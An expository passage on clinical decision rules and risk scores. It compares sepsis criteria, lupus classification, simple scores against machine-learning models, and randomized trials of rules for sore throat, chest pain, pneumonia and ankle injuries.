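Drug trials used this definition to choose their patients for more than twenty years before anyone tested the two-criteria threshold on a large scale. Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, examined records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand and found 109,663 patients with an infection and a failing organ. Of these, 13,278 (12.1%) met fewer than two SIRS criteria, so by the official definition they did not have severe sepsis. About 16% of them died, according to UMEM's *SIRS and Severe Sepsis Screening*, a teaching summary of the study. Between 2000 and 2013, the death rate fell from 36.1% to 18.3% among patients who met the definition and from 27.7% to 9.3% among those who didn't. The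 two groups improved at about the same pace, as we would expect if they had the same disease.

The death rate rose steadily with each additional criterion, without the jump between one and two that would be expected if two criteria marked a real boundary. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, each additional criterion raised the odds of death by 13%. For a patient with a 15% risk of death, one more criterion would raise the risk to 16.6%, and going from no criteria to all four would raise it only to about 22%.

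Even the best possible count may have no jump, so the absence of one is not a fault in itself. But "two of four" then has to be justified by the harm that errors cause. When patients already have an infection and a failing organ, it is hard to see what a doctor gains by withholding the diagnosis from one in eight of them. The 13% is more worrying, because it means that the count does little to predict who will die.

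These patients were all already in intensive care, so the study doesn't show how well SIRS finds sepsis on an ordinary ward. SIRS does seem to miss a similar share of patients elsewhere. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3*, a smaller study from a hospital in Sichuan, China, used a newer definition of sepsis and found that 93 of 631 patients (15%) met fewer than two criteria.

A count also treats its criteria as interchangeable. Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested this on 131,016 patients with infection, organ failure and at least one SIRS criterion in *The Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome Criteria and Their Differential Association with Mortality*. They separated high from low temperature and high from low white cell count, though the rule counts either extreme as the same criterion.

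| SIRS criteria met in the first 24 hours | Count | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature only | 1 | 10.1% |
| Fast breathing only | 1 | 10.6% |
| Low temperature only | 1 | 14.4% |
| Fast heart rate only | 1 | 15.8% |
| Low white cell count only | 1 | 20.0% |
| Fast breathing and high temperature | 2 | 11.5% |
| Fast heart rate and low white cell count | 2 | 30.8% |

A patient whose only sign is a low white cell count does not meet the two-of-four rule, despite a 20% risk of death, while one with fever and fast breathing meets it with a risk of 11.5%. Adjusting for how ill the patients were in other respects barely changed the differences, which persisted over 15 years as death rates fell for everybody. A point score could easily fix part of the problem by giving a low white cell count more points than a high one.

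SIRS was meant to detect sepsis, so death is a harsh test of it. A sign that reveals an infection well may still be poor at predicting who will die of it. But if the purpose of "any two" was to gather similar patients for a trial, the patients it selects are not very similar, since their risks of death range from 11.5% to 30.8%.

### qSOFA and its successors

In 2016 an international group removed SIRS from the definition of sepsis. According to the review article *Immunomodulatory therapy for sepsis*, sepsis is now defined as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection, and doctors recognize it by a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems and needs blood tests, so the group offered qSOFA, the two-of-three bedside count from the first section, for patients outside intensive care.

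qSOFA had a better statistical pedigree than most counts. Its designers fitted a regression to one half of a large set of American hospital records, reduced it to three one-point criteria and tested these on the other half. Among patients outside intensive care, its AUC for death in hospital was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for SIRS. The Birmingham pneumonia study later measured 0.62. Some of that drop probably reflects the patients, because a score has an easier job ranking people with every kind of infection, from trivial to overwhelming, than ranking people who are all in hospital with pneumonia.

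The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes the main international sepsis guidelines, advised in 2021 against using qSOFA alone to screen for sepsis. The current edition, SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends NEWS, its revision NEWS2, a similar early warning score called MEWS, or SIRS instead, and rates the evidence as moderately certain. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the reason is that qSOFA is less sensitive.

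So hospitals may now screen with the same SIRS count that the experts dropped from the definition ten years earlier. The two decisions are compatible because errors have different consequences in a screening test and a definition. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* reports that among patients with suspected infection, SIRS had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 41% for death within 28 days. It would flag 59 of every 100 survivors, which is tolerable if a flag only prompts a doctor to examine the patient, but much less so if it settles the diagnosis. A hospital could also make qSOFA more sensitive by lowering its threshold from two to one, but with only three criteria there is no setting in between.

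Updating a rule can change who is diagnosed, even if the rule keeps its form. The group that maintains SOFA published SOFA-2 in October 2025. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, the update added newer drugs and devices that support failing organs, moved the cut points to match the risk of death and allowed substitutes for missing measurements. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* applied both versions to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection in the United States and the Netherlands. The versions agreed on 89.6% of them. Another 3.5% had sepsis only under the old score and 6.8% only under the new one, so about 7,700 patients would gain or lose the diagnosis. Most of the disagreements came from the lung and kidney items.

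The new guidelines for children adopt a separate, data-driven definition of sepsis, according to *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) from ESICM, the European intensive care society. Under this definition, the Phoenix criteria of 2024, a child with a suspected infection has sepsis at two or more points for trouble with breathing, circulation, clotting or the brain. In hospital records from several countries, 7.1% of the children who met the criteria in well-resourced hospitals died, compared with 28.5% in poorly resourced ones. A hospital that printed the death rate from one setting on its card would be badly wrong in the other.

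### Counting against weighting in lupus

Sepsis researchers replaced one count with another count and a point score for organ damage. Lupus specialists replaced a count with a weighted score and tested both on the same people.

In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, including the skin, joints, kidneys, blood and brain. Researchers need a common definition so that their studies enrol comparable patients. The American College of Rheumatology's 1997 definition required at least four of eleven criteria. Four of the criteria concern the skin and mouth: a rash across the cheeks, a disc-shaped rash, sensitivity to sunlight and mouth ulcers. The others are arthritis, inflammation around the heart or lungs, kidney disease, seizures or psychosis, blood disorders, antibodies typical of lupus, and *antinuclear antibodies*, which nearly everyone with lupus has but many other people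 have too.

Under the 1997 rule, a hypothetical patient with all four skin and mouth signs and nothing else qualifies as having lupus. Another has severe lupus inflammation in a kidney biopsy, antinuclear antibodies and an antibody that is highly specific to lupus. The rule excludes this second patient, who meets only three criteria, though few kidney specialists would hesitate to diagnose lupus.

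The European and American rheumatology societies jointly published a weighted set of criteria in 2019. Patients must first test positive for antinuclear antibodies. Each finding then earns 2 to 10 points, and a patient needs at least 10 points, including at least one clinical finding such as arthritis or kidney disease. Only the highest-scoring finding in each of ten groups counts. The kidney patient now gets 10 points for the biopsy and 6 for the specific antibody. The skin patient gets at most 6, because all four signs belong to one group. The designers, like the Jones committee in 1956, wanted to avoid counting one problem several times.

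The developers tested the new set on 696 people with lupus and 574 with similar-looking conditions. They also tested a third set, from 2012, which counts items from a longer list.

| Criteria | Form | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | at least 4 of 11 | 82.8% | 93.4% |
| 2012 | at least 4 of 17, with at least one clinical and one laboratory finding, or a kidney biopsy | 96.7% | 83.7% |
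| 2019 | at least 10 weighted points, after an entry test | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The weighted set identified about 93 more of the 696 patients than the 1997 count did, with no additional false positives. The 2012 count identified as many patients as the weighted set, but it misclassified about 94 of the 574 other people, compared with 38 for the weighted set.

The weights alone may not explain the 2019 set's performance, because it also differs from the older sets in its entry test, its list of findings and its rule against double counting. The 2012 result suggests that a better list of findings can raise sensitivity without any weights. To isolate the effect of weighting, researchers would have to keep the 2019 findings and groups, give each group one point, and choose the best threshold.

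The reference diagnosis was the opinion of specialists at the centres that supplied the cases. Such centres tend to submit patients with clear diagnoses, so sensitivity and specificity are probably higher here than they would be among people with early, ambiguous symptoms.

### Simple scores and complex models on the same patients

The lupus comparison was between two hand-scored rules. Several studies have compared hand-scored rules with models that need a computer, and in nearly all of them the computer model used more information. The table lists the number of inputs for each rule and model. Where a study tested many complex models, the table shows the one with the highest AUC, except in the last row, which shows the study's chosen model.

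| Outcome | Inputs, simple score | AUC | Inputs, complex model | AUC | Test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital with COVID-19 | 8 | 0.77 | about 40 | 0.78 | British patients, a later period |
| Death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 7 | 0.83 | dozens | 0.90 | seven hospitals in one American system |
| Heart complications, stroke or death after surgery | 6 | 0.69 | 9 | 0.74 | a second Istanbul hospital |
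| Appendicitis in children | 8 | 0.93 | 12 | 0.996 | same Turkish hospitals, same year |
| High risk of falling in hospital | 40 | 0.91 | 40 | 0.94 | records held back at the same three hospitals |
| Death within 28 days, sepsis with liver injury | 5 | 0.67 | 31 | 0.76 | a Chinese hospital, after training on American records |

The British research network ISARIC developed the 4C score for COVID-19 in 2020. The network built it from data on 35,463 patients admitted during the first months of the pandemic and tested it on 22,361 admitted in the following weeks. The score runs from 0 to 21. Age contributes up to 7 points, and the rest come from sex, other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen level, alertness and two blood tests. Among the test patients, 1% of those with 3 points or fewer died, compared with 62% of those with 15 or more. Fifteen older scores had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.76 on the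 same test patients.

XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, used about five times as many inputs as the 4C score and gained roughly 0.01 in AUC. The 4C score does so well partly because, unlike a plain count, it divides age into five bands and several other measurements into three, which keeps much of the information that a single cut point would discard. Its risk percentages come from 2020, before vaccines, so a hospital would have to measure the risks again before quoting them to a patient now.

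The second row shows the clearest advantage for a complex model. Dana Edelson and colleagues (2024) ran six early warning systems on the records of about 363,000 hospital stays. Three, including NEWS, can be scored by hand, and three were commercial computer systems. The boosted-tree system eCART had the highest AUC, at 0.895. NEWS had 0.829 and the other two computer systems had 0.828 and 0.808, so NEWS ranked patients as well as one of them and slightly better than the other. When Edelson's team set each system to catch as many deteriorating patients as NEWS does at a score of 5, about 17% of eCART's alarms were correct, against 6% for the weakest computer system.

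Two things make eCART's lead over NEWS harder to interpret. Edelson and another member of the team had helped to invent eCART, and eCART uses laboratory results along with vital signs, while NEWS uses only observations that a nurse can make at the bedside. Part of the gap of 0.066 must come from the blood tests, and we can't tell from the study how much. This hardly matters to a hospital choosing what to install, because it has the blood tests anyway, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how much the method of combining evidence helps.

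In *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on 707 surgery patients at one Istanbul hospital and tested them on 378 at another. The simple rule was AUB-HAS2, which gives one point each for heart disease, heart symptoms, older age, anaemia, emergency surgery and surgery on blood vessels. Across both hospitals, serious complications within 30 days occurred in 1 of the 227 patients with no points, 6 of the 321 with one point, 22 of the 295 with two and 25 of the 168 with three.

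None of the ten algorithms was significantly better than the count. *Naive Bayes*, among the simplest of the ten, had the highest AUC, 0.738 against 0.690 for the count. It multiplies the odds by one factor per finding, as in the invented disease from the mathematics section. It never predicted a risk above 7.2%, although 10% of the new patients had a complication, so a doctor who acted only at a predicted risk of 10% or more would never have acted.

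"Not significantly better" is a weak result here, because only 38 of the new patients had complications, too few to tell a real gain of 0.05 from chance. The models had also been trained on only 27 such cases. For a doctor who acts at a 10% risk, one of the boosted models looked better on net benefit, at 0.027 against 0.005 for the count. That is equivalent to finding about 22 more true cases per thousand patients with no additional false alarms. The count, however, had the advantage of including emergency surgery, which accounted for 49% of operations at the second hospital and was not among the models' nine inputs.

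Aydın, Sarnıç and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Machine Learning-Derived Appendicitis Score in Children*, report the most striking result in the table, an AUC of 0.996 for a random forest against 0.926 for the Pediatric Appendicitis Score, an established ten-point score. They call the 3,036 test patients an external set, but these patients came from the same 13 hospitals in the same year as the 8,586 training patients. Appendicitis was present in 94% of the test patients and 46% of the training patients, a very large difference for two groups from the same emergency departments.

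The published numbers are also inconsistent. A test's accuracy is a weighted average of its sensitivity and specificity, so it has to lie between them. The Pediatric Appendicitis Score's reported accuracy of 84.3% is below both its sensitivity of 87.2% and its specificity of 85.8%. Another old score, Alvarado, has a reported accuracy of 74%, but its sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 85% would give about 36% when 94% of the children are ill.

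White cell counts were nearly the same in children with and without appendicitis, although a raised count is a classic sign of the disease. The clearest differences were in the average size of red cells and platelets, which can depend on a child's age and on the laboratory's equipment. If appendicitis cases and other cases came disproportionately from different hospitals, a flexible model such as the random forest could separate them by differences between the machines that analysed their blood. Aydın and colleagues don't test for this, and a trial of the model at a hospital outside the network would settle the question.

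### Falls, and the problem of the missing truth

The fall-risk study is the cleanest comparison of methods because both methods use the same inputs. Nurses at the Johns Hopkins hospitals in Maryland score every patient on 18 yes/no items, such as incontinence, an unsteady gait or a recent fall, and the total puts the patient in a low, moderate or high band, with thresholds of 6 and 13. Experts had chosen the points for each item. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) kept the items and thresholds but used a computer to choose new points, on the condition that a worse finding never earned fewer points than a milder one of the same kind.

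The old points had an AUC of 0.86, the new ones 0.90 and XGBoost 0.93, so better weights closed about half of the gap between the old points and XGBoost. Adding 22 items from the hospital records raised the AUC of the new points only to 0.91 and that of XGBoost to 0.94. However, the new points are decimals such as 4.3, and adding up 40 of them by hand would be impractical.

These AUCs measure agreement with nurses' decisions about care, not accuracy in predicting falls. Falls are rare (498 patients in about 54,000 stays had one), and nurses work to prevent them in the patients they worry about. The researchers therefore labelled patients by the care they received. Patients were "high risk" if they had at least six special measures, such as a bed alarm or constant observation, in each three-day stretch for at least half of the stay, and "low risk" if they had at most one. Training the models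 on nurses' decisions may explain why the new score gives no points for a recent fall, which used to earn five.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also report how the scores classified the 498 patients who fell, which is a rough check against the real outcome. The old score put 183 of them in the high band, and the new one with all 40 items put 249 there. But the new score also increased the total number of patients in that band to about 13,200 from 7,300, so most of the improvement in catching falls came from flagging more patients. The share of high-band patients who went on to fall dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%.

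The study's main estimate is that the new score could protect 35 more high-risk patients a week in a 500-bed hospital. But most of the patients labeled high risk in the study got that label because nurses were already giving them the special measures, so flagging them adds little protection.

### Machine learning against ordinary regression

In the sepsis study in the last row of the table, *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried 100 combinations of methods on American intensive care records and tested the chosen models on 229 patients in Xiaogan, China. For predicting death within 28 days, they chose a logistic regression. Its AUC fell from 0.85 on held-back American patients to 0.76 in China, where a shorter regression did just as well (0.762 against 0.763).

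The simple comparison score was a reduced version of SOFA. It gave one point for each failing organ, out of five, and had an AUC of 0.67. The Chinese records lacked the lung measurement, and Yao and colleagues scored each remaining organ as failing or not, instead of from 0 to 4. A full SOFA score might have narrowed the gap.

Systematic reviews suggest that regression often performs as well as more flexible methods. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 71 medical studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning had a higher AUC on average, by a margin equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. The most likely explanation is that careless testing inflates the scores of flexible models most, since they can fit more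 of the noise. A later review by Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) rated 87% of the analyses in 152 machine-learning studies at high risk of bias. Erdoğan and colleagues, reviewing the literature in 2026, likewise find that machine learning has no consistent advantage over a well-built regression for this kind of data.

The 2019 review is limited by the size of its studies, which appeared in 2016 and 2017 and typically had about 1,250 patients. Flexible methods have the least data to learn from in samples that small. In Edelson's records, which covered hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, a boosted-tree system performed best by a wide margin. The reviews also compare machine learning with regression run on a computer using exact measurements, so a tie between them doesn't show how far behind a card with cut points and whole numbers is.

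### From a regression to a card

*Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model* (Basta Nikolić, Vasin and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression meant to identify women with sudden pelvic pain who needed urgent treatment, for example for appendicitis or a pregnancy outside the womb. The researchers built it on 3,360 hospital visits in Novi Sad, Serbia, between 2013 and 2019, and tested it on 1,440 visits by other women between 2020 and 2022.

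| Version | AUC on later visits |
|---|---|
| Regression with exact measurements | 0.845 |
| The same, with five measurements cut into yes/no criteria | 0.788 |
| The same, with weights rounded to whole points | 0.785 |

The five measurements were age, temperature, two blood tests for inflammation and the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure. Applying cut points to them lowered performance by 0.057 and rounding the weights lowered it by 0.003, so cut points caused 95% of the loss. This result, from real patients, agrees with the earlier calculation that cut points usually lower performance more than equal weights do.

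Rounding also let small differences in the weights change the card's points, which the AUC does not show. The team divided each weight by 0.40 and rounded to the nearest whole number. The weight for a positive pregnancy test together with suspicious fluid on the ultrasound was 0.264, which gave 0.66 and rounded to one point. A weight below 0.20 would have given zero points. To see how often chance would change the points, the team drew 800 random samples from their own patients, with some women appearing more than once and others not at all, and rebuilt the card from each. They got 798 different cards, and only one matched the original. The points for the pregnancy-and-fluid item changed in 58.5% of the samples.

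The predictions varied much less than the points, as Wainer's argument about weights would suggest. A typical woman's estimated risk moved by 3.4 percentage points between the original and a rebuilt version. Removing the one unstable item left the AUC at 0.844 and reduced the number of different cards to 102. Doctors who argue over whether a finding should get two points or three are therefore often arguing about a difference due to chance in the sample. Giving every criterion one point would end that argument, though chance would still affect which criteria were included.

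The card performed worst at its intended purpose, identifying women at low risk. The team had decided beforehand to use the highest threshold that still caught 95% of urgent cases in the original data. That threshold was −1, the lowest possible score. Only one finding, a thickened wall of the fallopian tube, carried a negative point, so a woman counted as low risk only if she had that abnormality and none of the others on the card. A woman with normal findings scored 0, so she did not count as low risk.

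Among the 1,440 later visits, the card classified 42 as low risk, and one of those women had appendicitis. The regression, with its threshold set by the same 95% requirement, classified 589 as low risk and missed 17 of the 259 urgent cases. Raising the card's threshold by one point, to 0, would have classified 161 women as low risk and missed eight urgent cases. No threshold between these two was possible because the card's scores are whole numbers.

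## Trials of rules in clinical care

A hospital can adopt a rule that ranks patients well and see no change in their outcomes. Doctors may ignore the rule, or accept its result but have no better care to offer. They may also have reached the same conclusion without it, as the Johns Hopkins nurses in the fall study already had about most of the patients labelled high risk.

Suppose a rule's advice differs from the doctor's plan for 200 of 1,000 patients. If doctors change their plans for 100 of them, and the change prevents harm to one in 20 of those 100, five patients benefit. Improving the rule's AUC may not change the share of doctors who follow it. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* lists accuracy, how doctors interpret a probability and their willingness to follow a rule as separate influences on its effect. To measure that effect,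 researchers therefore have to compare doctors who use the rule with doctors who give usual care.

A randomized trial randomly assigns some patients to the new kind of care. But a doctor who has learned a five-item score for one patient will find it hard to ignore it when treating the next, so many researchers randomize whole practices or hospitals. This requires more patients, because people treated in the same place tend to get similar care.

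Four rules with well-known trials differ in form and in how often doctors acted on them.

| Rule | Form | Advice for the lowest-risk patients | How often doctors followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeverPAIN, for sore throat | count of five criteria | 0 or 1: no antibiotics | 85% of all consultations |
| HEART, for chest pain | point score, five items worth 0 to 2 each | 0 to 3: home, no further tests | 59% of low-risk patients |
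| Pneumonia severity index | point score, 20 items | 90 or less: treatment at home | 69% of low-risk patients |
| Ottawa ankle rules | "any of" three findings | none: no X-ray | 95% of patients with a completed form |

### Sore throat

Most sore throats clear up without treatment, and antibiotics shorten them only a little. Antibiotics help slightly more when the cause is streptococcus bacteria, so GPs want to know which patients have them. The FeverPAIN score gives one point each for fever in the past 24 hours, pus on the tonsils, seeing the doctor within three days of falling ill, inflamed tonsils, and the absence of a cough or runny nose. Two count thresholds determine treatment. Patients who score 0 or 1 get no antibiotics. Those who score 2 or 3, about 39% of whom have streptococci, get a prescription to collect after a few days if they are no better. Those who score 4 or 5, about 63%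 of whom have streptococci, get antibiotics immediately.

*Clinical score and rapid antigen detection test to guide antibiotic use* (Little, Hobbs and colleagues, 2013) reports the second phase of the PRISM trial, which tested the rule on 631 patients aged three or over at 21 English general practices. A computer assigned each patient to one of three plans. In the first, every patient got a delayed prescription. In the second, the doctor used the score. In the third, the doctor also used the score, but gave patients with three or more points a rapid throat-swab test and offered no antibiotics if it was negative.

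| | Delayed prescription for all | Score | Score and rapid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 207 | 211 | 213 |
| Doctor followed the plan | 79% | 85% | 84% |
| Patient used antibiotics | 46% | 37% | 35% |
| Severity of symptoms on days 2 to 4, compared with the first group | | 0.33 lower | 0.30 lower |

Patients rated their symptoms from 0 to 6, and about 80% returned their ratings. A difference of 0.33 is equivalent to one patient in three rating the sore throat a slight problem instead of a moderately bad one. Symptoms that were at least moderately bad lasted a median of four days with the score and five without it. The rapid test took about five minutes and added no measurable benefit. Little and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the test detects only one of the three groups of streptococci that the score was meant to find.

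The evidence for these gains has weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for the symptom difference runs from 0.02 to 0.64, so it only just excludes zero. Patients rated their own symptoms knowing which treatment they were getting. Little and colleagues reported a 29% fall in antibiotic use after adjusting for fever and initial symptom severity, but the unadjusted fall was 18%. Some adjustment was reasonable, because more patients in the score group had a fever.

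In an earlier phase, PRISM used a different score, whose AUC had fallen from 0.76 in the patients used to build it to 0.65 in a second group. There were no significant differences between the plans among the 1,129 patients in that phase. The team switched to FeverPAIN because of the poor AUC and, properly, did so without looking at the trial's results. Still, testing two versions of a score gave the trial two chances of success, and one version succeeded narrowly.

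Patients surprisingly did better with fewer antibiotics, perhaps partly because nobody in the comparison group was supposed to start them on the first day. The score let doctors treat the most likely cases immediately and withhold antibiotics from the least likely. In their review of trials of diagnostic rules, *Systematic review of the effects of care*, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) point out that the effect on symptoms might differ where doctors already prescribe early and often.

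The advice also depends on how common streptococci are. *Diagnostic accuracy of Fever-PAIN and Centor criteria for bacterial throat infection* tested the score on patients from another trial and found it less accurate. Of these patients, 16% had streptococci, compared with 34% in the PRISM studies. Even if the score had separated patients with and without streptococci equally well, the risk at four or five points would have dropped from 63% to about 39%, the level at which PRISM's doctors gave only a delayed prescription.

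A German trial of an older count had a disappointing result. The Centor score gives one point each for pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender neck glands, fever, and no cough. The McIsaac version adds a point for children under 15 and subtracts one for people over 45. A national guideline advised GPs to consider antibiotics for the more severely affected patients with at least three points. Wächtler, Kaduszkiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of a guideline or an additional rapid strep test*, randomized 61 practices to the guideline, the guideline with a rapid test, or usual care, and recruited 520 patients.

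Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 52% of patients in the guideline group and 43% in each of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Laboratory swabs found the relevant streptococci in only about 15% of patients. Only 35% of patients in the guideline group had three or more points, so at least about a third of the prescriptions in that group went to people below the threshold. In the group with rapid tests, 35 of the 90 patients with a negative result still got antibiotics. Individual practices prescribed to anywhere from none to all of their patients, whichever group they were in. Only 32% of patients said they wanted antibiotics.

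PRISM counted the patients who took antibiotics, while the German trial counted prescriptions, including delayed ones. PRISM also gave doctors an instruction for every score, including "no antibiotics" for the lowest scores, while the German guideline only asked them to consider antibiotics above a threshold.

### Chest pain

About one in five people who come to an emergency department with chest pain has a heart problem that needs urgent treatment. The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the patient's *h*istory, *e*lectrocardiogram, *a*ge, *r*isk factors and *t*roponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Its designers chose the items and points from clinical experience, without using regression, much as Apgar had chosen the five signs for newborn babies.

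Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, tested the score in a *stepped-wedge* trial of 3,648 patients at nine Dutch hospitals. All nine began with usual care, and every six weeks one more hospital, picked at random, switched to the score. This allowed the researchers to compare each hospital with itself before the switch, and the staggered dates helped them separate the effect of the score from changes over time. Doctors were supposed to reassure and discharge patients with 0 to 3 points, keep those with 4 to 6 for observation, and treat those with 7 or more promptly.

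| HEART score | Patients | Major cardiac event within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 715 | 2.0% |
| 4–6 | 861 | 20.3% |
| 7–10 | 190 | 73.7% |

The trial mainly tested whether the score was safe. Major events, including heart attacks, procedures to open or bypass arteries, and deaths, happened to 18.9% of patients under the score and 22.2% under usual care. After adjustment for time and hospital, the rate was 1.3 percentage points lower with the score, and the data were compatible with a rate up to 2.1 points higher. The team had decided in advance that an increase of less than 3 points would count as safe. This is a weak test of harm, though, because the events presumably included heart attacks already under way when patients arrived, which no score could have prevented.

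The 2.0% among low scorers is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home. It represents 14 people, one of whom died four weeks later of an unknown cause. That patient's score was recorded as 3 because someone added it up wrongly. The patient was over 65 and had had a stroke, so the correct score was 4, high enough for hospital admission.

The score did not clearly save resources. Doctors admitted 31% of patients to hospital with the score and 34% under usual care, and after adjustment Poldervaart and colleagues found no significant difference in early discharges, readmissions or later visits. Costs per patient were €197 lower with the score, but the interval ran from €876 lower to €450 higher.

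The most likely reason is that doctors overrode the advice for 291 of the 715 low-risk patients, or 41%. (The article's discussion gives 18%, the figure for all patients.) They admitted most of the 291 or kept them for long observation, and repeated the troponin test in 170. They gave no reason for more than half of the 291 and cited intuition for 70. Of the 67 low-risk patients they admitted, seven had a heart problem. If a doctor sends home a hundred such patients, about two can be expected to have a major event, and the doctor would probably remember them.

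An American hospital had better results with the HEART Pathway, which combines the score with a second troponin test three hours later. Sanders and colleagues report that 57% of patients in the pathway group had further heart tests within 30 days, compared with 69% under usual care. Doctors still ordered tests for 19 of 66 low-risk patients, none of whom had a major event in the following month. If doctors had always followed the pathway, 53% of patients would have gone home early instead of 40%.

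### Pneumonia

The pneumonia severity index starts with the patient's age in years, subtracts 10 for women, and adds 10 to 30 points for each of up to 18 other findings, including cancer, confusion, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests. The total determines the patient's risk class, and patients with 90 points or fewer can usually be treated safely at home.

The index can give a very different result from CURB-65. The 71-year-old woman from the first section scored 3 points on CURB-65, which put her in the high-risk band. On the index she starts with 61 points. Her urea of 9.2 and her 24 breaths a minute add none, because the cut points are about 11 and 30, and the index does not use the lower blood pressure figure. If her other results are normal, she stays at 61, well inside the range for treatment at home.

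Thomas Marrie and colleagues published a trial of the index in 2000. According to Chessman's summary for other doctors, the trial included 1,743 patients at 20 Canadian hospitals, which were randomly assigned to adopt a new care programme or continue their usual care. Hospitals in the programme admitted 31% of low-risk patients and used 4.4 bed days per patient, compared with 49% and 6.1 bed days at the other hospitals. Deaths, complications, readmissions and quality of life after six weeks were about the same in both groups.

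The programme also specified an antibiotic, levofloxacin, and gave staff criteria for switching patients to tablets and sending them home, which may have shortened stays more than the index did. The fall in low-risk admissions is the result most plausibly due to the index, though doctors still admitted almost a third of the patients whom they could have treated at home under the programme. *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support Software* reports that most major guidelines now base the choice between home and hospital on a severity score together with clinical judgement, which leaves room for such decisions.

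### Ankle injuries

Emergency doctors used to X-ray nearly every injured ankle, although few were broken. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient with pain around the ankle needs an X-ray if any of these holds:

- tenderness along the back edge or at the tip of the outer ankle bone
- the same on the inner ankle bone
- inability to put weight on the foot, both just after the injury and in the emergency department

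A similar list covers the middle of the foot. An "any of" rule catches almost every fracture but leads to many unnecessary X-rays. This is acceptable because the alternative was to X-ray nearly everyone.

The first study of the rules in practice, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), compared two hospitals without randomizing them. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% in the hospital that introduced the rules and rose in the other. Stiell, Wells and colleagues then introduced the rules at eight Canadian hospitals with a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters, and reported the results in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995). They compared 6,288 patients seen in the year before with 6,489 seen in a year afterwards.

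The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 if they had one. The researchers telephoned 1,301 patients who had gone home without an X-ray and found seven with fractures, but doctors had applied the rules correctly to only one of them. Among 732 people whose X-rays had seemed clear, three had fractures. All ten fractures healed normally.

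Doctors followed the rules for 95% of the patients for whom they completed a study form. They left the form blank for 23% of patients, and may have followed the rules less often with them. The study had no comparison hospitals, so part of the 22-percentage-point drop could have had other causes, but a drop that large at hospitals of very different kinds is hard to explain without the rules.

A French trial was randomized, but it included only five hospitals, all in Paris. Sanders and colleagues report that doctors X-rayed 76% of patients in the hospitals with the rules and 99% in the others. Doctors later found three fractures among patients who had not had an X-ray, all of them in the hospitals with the rules. Nobody followed patients up systematically, so there may have been more.

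The way a hospital introduces the rules seems to matter a great deal. At ten Canadian hospitals, X-ray use rose from 73% to 78% after teaching sessions, even though doctors praised both the rules and the sessions. It fell from 75% to 65% at five hospitals that had declined the sessions because they were already introducing the rules themselves. In another Canadian trial, staff applied the rules when patients arrived and sent those who met them straight to X-ray. Everyone else saw a doctor who could still order an X-ray, just as they would have without the rules. The number of X-rays stayed about the same, and the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

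It is unclear whether computer reminders increase the use of decision rules. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules* reports that pop-up messages at a Boston clinic raised use of the ankle rules from 62% to 93%. But its table lists the 62% with a group of 374 patients, the same number it gives for the period after the messages began, so use may have fallen instead. *Are Electronic Notifications in Imaging Order Communication Systems an Effective Means of Changing Clinicians' Behaviour?* describes a hospital that added a notice to its X-ray request system. The share of ankle requests that met the rules was 45.1% before and 45.7% after.

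That second study probably measured what doctors wrote on the request more than what they did at the bedside. Before the notice, 201 of 366 requests did not meet the rules, and 44 of those 201 patients had a fracture. The rules miss almost no fractures when doctors apply them properly, so the doctors had probably found tenderness in these 44 patients and not recorded it.

Doctors followed the ankle rules much more readily than the HEART score. Stiell and colleagues credit the rules' simplicity, since a doctor gets a yes-or-no answer on whether to X-ray instead of a probability. The harm from an error may matter at least as much, because a missed heart attack can kill, while a missed ankle fracture usually means a few more days of pain.

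### How many rules have had a trial

Sanders and colleagues searched for randomized trials of diagnostic rules published up to September 2016. They screened more than 12,500 titles and found 27 trials, covering 14 conditions. Three of the trials, including PRISM, had patients' health as their main outcome. Most of the others measured doctors' decisions, such as whether to write a prescription or order a scan. Twenty of the 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of the six points the reviewers checked. In a 2016 review of rules for primary care, Emma Wallace and colleagues also found few that had been tested for their effect on care.

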